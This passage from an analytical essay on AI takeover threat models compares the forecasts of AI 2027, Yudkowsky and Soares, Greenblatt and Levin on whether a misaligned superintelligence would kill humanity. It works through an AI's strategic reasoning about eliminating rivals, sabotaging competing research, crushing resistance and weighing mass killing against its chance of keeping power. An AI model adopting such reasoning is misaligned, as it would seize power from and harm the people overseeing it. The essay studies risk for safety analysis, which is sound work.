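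Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines and people in bunkers. The hunt fits this reading less well, because so few people could hardly obstruct anything. The scenario gives no reason for it, but Agent-5's instruction to eliminate potential threats would explain it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, considered a human-built rival to Agent-5 in a discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He thought academics or minor companies might work out in 2028 how to build a human-level AI that shared their goals, but too late to matter. Agent-5 might also sabotage their work, for example through regulation or distractions. He was therefore describing a small, skilled group that Agent-5 could stop without killing anyone.

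The scenario contains much less about rivals that might come from anywhere. One reader asked why it doesn't mention that by 2028 anyone could be running open-weight models as capable as the AIs that would be frightening in 2027. The team replied that they had thought about this a little, but without much confidence.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Nate Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it soon with anything like modern methods. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky defend that claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2023 post, Soares had treated the danger of a second superintelligence as a sufficient reason for an AI to kill everyone, but the book's website emphasizes other reasons.

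The website's *Resources for Chapter 5* page makes two relatively central points in answer to people who hope that a superintelligence would benefit humanity. Humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. Neither point depends on anyone being a danger to the AI. In a parable by Soares on another page, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an AI burns every human for fuel, then tears apart other stars, killing alien civilisations that had only just begun and had done nothing to it.

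Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* describes an interview in which Yudkowsky made the same point. People who build a skyscraper where there used to be an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants, and they do not fear the ants either.

According to *Forget woke chatbots*, a summary of his interview on the podcast Hard Fork, he also said a superintelligence might deliberately eliminate humanity to prevent anyone from building competing systems, or might wipe people out as collateral damage. A student's summary on a Bucknell University course site attributes to the book the milder worry that an AI would prefer automated infrastructure because humans could switch it off. That danger comes from the people who run the power supply, and an AI could end it by replacing them with machines.

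The threat of rivals therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but they would expect everyone to die even without it. So they have had little need to say whether only a few thousand engineers or almost anyone could build the next superintelligence.

Soares is the president of MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That estimate accounts for the chance that no AI takes over. If AI could cause extinction only by taking over, extinction after a takeover would have to be at least as likely.

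### The parts of Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt finds it implausible that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. In Redwood Research's notes, he guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 percent of people would die in expectation and the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. The first figure averages outcomes in which everyone dies, many die or hardly anyone does.

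These numbers, like MIRI's, are personal judgements. No AI has ever taken over, so nobody can check them against a record. Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and regretted that LessWrong's editors featured them. One reader doubted that anyone knows enough to put a number on the question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a similar complaint, that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". But the numbers show how much weight a writer gives to each cause of death, and Greenblatt estimates three causes separately.

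| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths | Must people be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people in expectation | No |
| An active wish to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths | No |
| The takeover itself, including keeping power afterwards | 5% | About 25% of people in expectation | Partly |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion does not wipe everyone out. If the three causes are independent, the chance that humanity survives all of them is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 percent, so the chance of extinction is about 22 percent. Adding the three extinction risks gives 24 percent, close to Greenblatt's rounded total.

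Without any deaths from the takeover itself, the 22 percent would fall only to about 18 percent. Those four points include people killed by an AI already in power, but Greenblatt also counts people who die while an AI is still seizing power and people who die in failed attempts. His notes do not mention a rival built by survivors. On his figures, the danger from surviving humans contributes at most about a fifth of the risk of extinction, and probably much less.

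The takeover accounts for a larger share of the deaths. If industrial expansion has an 85 percent chance of not causing extinction, and the takeover then kills an expected 25 percent of people, the takeover's overall expected death toll is about 21 percent of humanity. About four of those 21 percentage points come from extinction. The other 17 come from takeovers that kill many people but leave others alive, as we might expect if an AI could make itself safe enough without killing everyone.

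Greenblatt's figure for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether an AI would care about people. Like Paul Christiano, he thinks keeping everyone alive would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. He gives an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to do this, either because it cared slightly about people or because it expected a reward from others who did, such as aliens it might meet.

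He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or was racing other AIs. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 percent. After small adjustments for AIs that care a great deal or do not want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25 percent.

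A reader who accepted much of this reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 15 percent instead of 85 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70 percent to 12 percent. Expansion would then probably kill nearly everyone, even though humans would be no more dangerous to the AI than before. Greenblatt, that reader and MIRI can therefore disagree widely about the chance of extinction even if they agree about how much an AI would have to fear from humans.

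Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. In the discussion below the notes, he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at about 35 percent, and the chance of something close to extinction at about 25 percent. He did not raise his figure for the takeover itself, so the share of the risk that comes from dangerous humans became even smaller.

### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

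Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of humanity, because it would have more trouble ensuring its victory while people were alive.

The stronger an AI is, the less killing people can improve its chance of keeping power. Suppose a weak AI has a 70 percent chance of keeping power if it leaves people alone. Killing them could add at most 30 percentage points. A strong AI with a 99.9 percent chance could gain at most a tenth of a point, so even a small reason to spare people could outweigh that gain.

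But a weak AI is also more likely to fail if it tries to kill people. If an attempt would provoke a response that cut its chance of keeping power from 70 to 50 percent, it would do better to wait. Greenblatt says that in the AI 2027 scenario, killing many people early would have risked a stronger human response when the AI could keep building up power instead. By the end, killing them made almost no difference to its chance of success.

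One commenter on Redwood Research's notes thought they underestimated the danger, and that extinction would by far most plausibly come from an AI killing people to make a takeover easier. The commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would face threats from missiles, sabotage or a competing AI, and that once it had enough robots, it could simplify the rest of its plan by killing nearly everyone.

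The three dangers on that list come from different people. Only a few governments have missiles, and building a competing AI would take researchers and a great many chips. Sabotage is the only one of the three that almost anyone could carry out, but the workers best placed to do it run the power stations and chip factories that a weak AI would still need. An AI would therefore have the clearest reason for mass killing after robots could replace those workers but before it was safe from everyone else. That period might be short or might never occur. In AI 2027, the AI kills people only once it has enough robots, and by then people are no longer a danger to it.

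Greenblatt also compared an AI takeover with a human coup. Coups kill surprisingly few people, and he thinks avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. Critics answered that plotters want a population to rule, while an AI would not. Greenblatt pointed out that rulers whose wealth comes from minerals need very few citizens. Another commenter replied that even those rulers fear sanctions and have to sell their minerals.

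Coups can also be nearly bloodless because a government exercises power through a few offices, barracks and broadcasting stations, so plotters who hold those do not have to fight everyone else. This reason does not depend on the plotters wanting subjects. If the means of stopping an AI were equally concentrated, it could also take over without killing many people.

Greenblatt asks whether killing 90 percent of people would improve an AI's chances over killing 30 percent. If the threat is concentrated, an AI that chooses its victims well gets nearly all the safety that killing can provide from the first small fraction of a percent. If the threat is diffuse, each further death makes the AI slightly safer. His estimate does not settle which is right, but he gives a low chance that the takeover itself would cause extinction, which suggests he expects the benefit to run out well before everyone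 is dead.

An AI might not have time to wait until it was strong. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that Agent-5 is patient because delaying space colonisation by a few years would lose it very little. An AI that expected another company's system to overtake it within months would lose far more by waiting. Greenblatt thinks mass deaths are more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, since it is then more likely that one of them would benefit from the deaths. In the case of a race between companies, the competitor the AI fears is already under development, and the people who could finish it are the employees of a few companies.

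### Levin's forecast of few deaths or extinction

In his 2026 reply, John Clark Levin considers intermediate death tolls less likely. He gives a 29 percent chance that humanity goes extinct or that a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent. These figures cover every future, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die on average.

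The 89 percent follows from the other figures if every takeover falls into the first two groups and those in the second kill half of humanity on average. The two groups have a combined probability of 37 percent, so the expected share of humanity killed in a takeover is (29 + 0.5 × 8) / 37, or about 89 percent. Levin therefore seems to assume that an AI takeover would almost never kill less than 1 percent of humanity.

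The average depends heavily on that assumption. If 29 of the 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, expected deaths after a takeover would be 33 / 66, or 50 percent. This matches Greenblatt's figure without changing anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Everyone with the skills to advance frontier AI and every soldier on active duty would total fewer than that. If an AI faced a concentrated threat and killed all of these people, the outcome would still fall in Levin's group with the fewest deaths, which also includes futures in which AI harmed nobody. His 89 percent estimate leaves almost no probability for such an outcome.

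Levin gives several reasons to expect the death toll to be either very low or very high. Societies can hold off a disaster until their defences fail, and then suffer far more. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until patients overwhelm them, and an army may protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He also compares a takeover to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill around half the passengers, because that happens only within a narrow range of speeds and angles.

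A crash is a poor comparison for killing out of fear, because an impact strikes every passenger at once, whatever they have done, while an AI could choose its victims. Human killers who chose their victims have often stopped partway. Burundi's government left most of the country's Hutu alive in 1972, and Poland lost about a sixth of its people in the Second World War. Those killers needed workers and had limited means, so an AI might not stop where they did, but even an AI able to kill everyone would need a reason to do it.

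### Whether resistance would force an AI to kill everyone

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back, so an AI would exterminate them if they failed to defeat it early. He doubts that an AI could kill billions of people and leave the survivors harmless enough for it to tolerate them for long.

People who cannot save themselves by surrendering have little reason to stop fighting, but they may lack the means to win. In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw Ghetto who knew that the Germans meant to kill them fought back with pistols and home-made bombs, and German forces crushed the uprising in under a month. The Germans had decided to exterminate the Jews before the uprising, so the resistance did not cause that decision.

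Levin's list of humanity's defences includes armed forces, power grids, hospitals and manufacturing supply chains. An AI that captured or destroyed these would have defeated organised resistance while most people were still alive, though many might then die without food or medicine. The survivors could hate the AI as much as before, but they would have few weapons, little electricity and no easy way to coordinate. Levin's argument shows that nothing could then prevent extermination, but not that the AI would still need to exterminate them.

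Killing everyone who organised or joined the resistance would also fall far short of killing everyone. If 5 percent of humanity took part, the AI would kill 400 million people and leave 7.6 billion. That would be the worst massacre in history, but Levin gives only an 8 percent chance to outcomes in this middle range. The AI would go on to kill everyone only if it expected new resisters to keep replacing the dead and found extermination easier than keeping weapons away from people.

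There is a serious possibility that new opponents would replace the people an AI killed. Poland's underground grew to hundreds of thousands of people despite the murder of much of the country's elite, and an AI that killed 400 million people would leave billions of grieving relatives. A small human occupying force could not guard that many people. An AI with billions of robots might be able to, but an AI without them would probably also struggle to kill 400 million people.

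Greenblatt suggests that an AI could expand without mass killing or a long war. It could build up enough industry to make shelters, move people into them, and only then make the rest of the planet uninhabitable. He guesses that this would delay the AI by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. People in the shelters would depend on the AI for air and food, so they would have hardly any power to resist.

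Moving eight billion people into shelters would be the dangerous part, because many would think the robots had come to kill them, and some would fight. An AI that cared only slightly about people might kill those who fought and shelter the rest, or might decide that the whole effort was not worth the trouble. Levin thinks the first choice requires an implausibly exact amount of concern, enough to provide the shelters but too little to avoid the deaths. Greenblatt's figures allow a wide range of concern, because he thinks an AI motivated to devote a billionth of its resources to people could provide the shelters, while only a much stronger motive would greatly reduce the killing involved in taking power.

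Levin's last argument is a reason to think extinction more likely even if humans are harmless. He notes that when current AI systems defy people, they are often hallucinating or acting out a malicious character, and he thinks a superintelligence might likewise kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. Such an AI might also misjudge who threatened it and kill billions of people out of fear, even if only a few thousand engineers could have built a rival.
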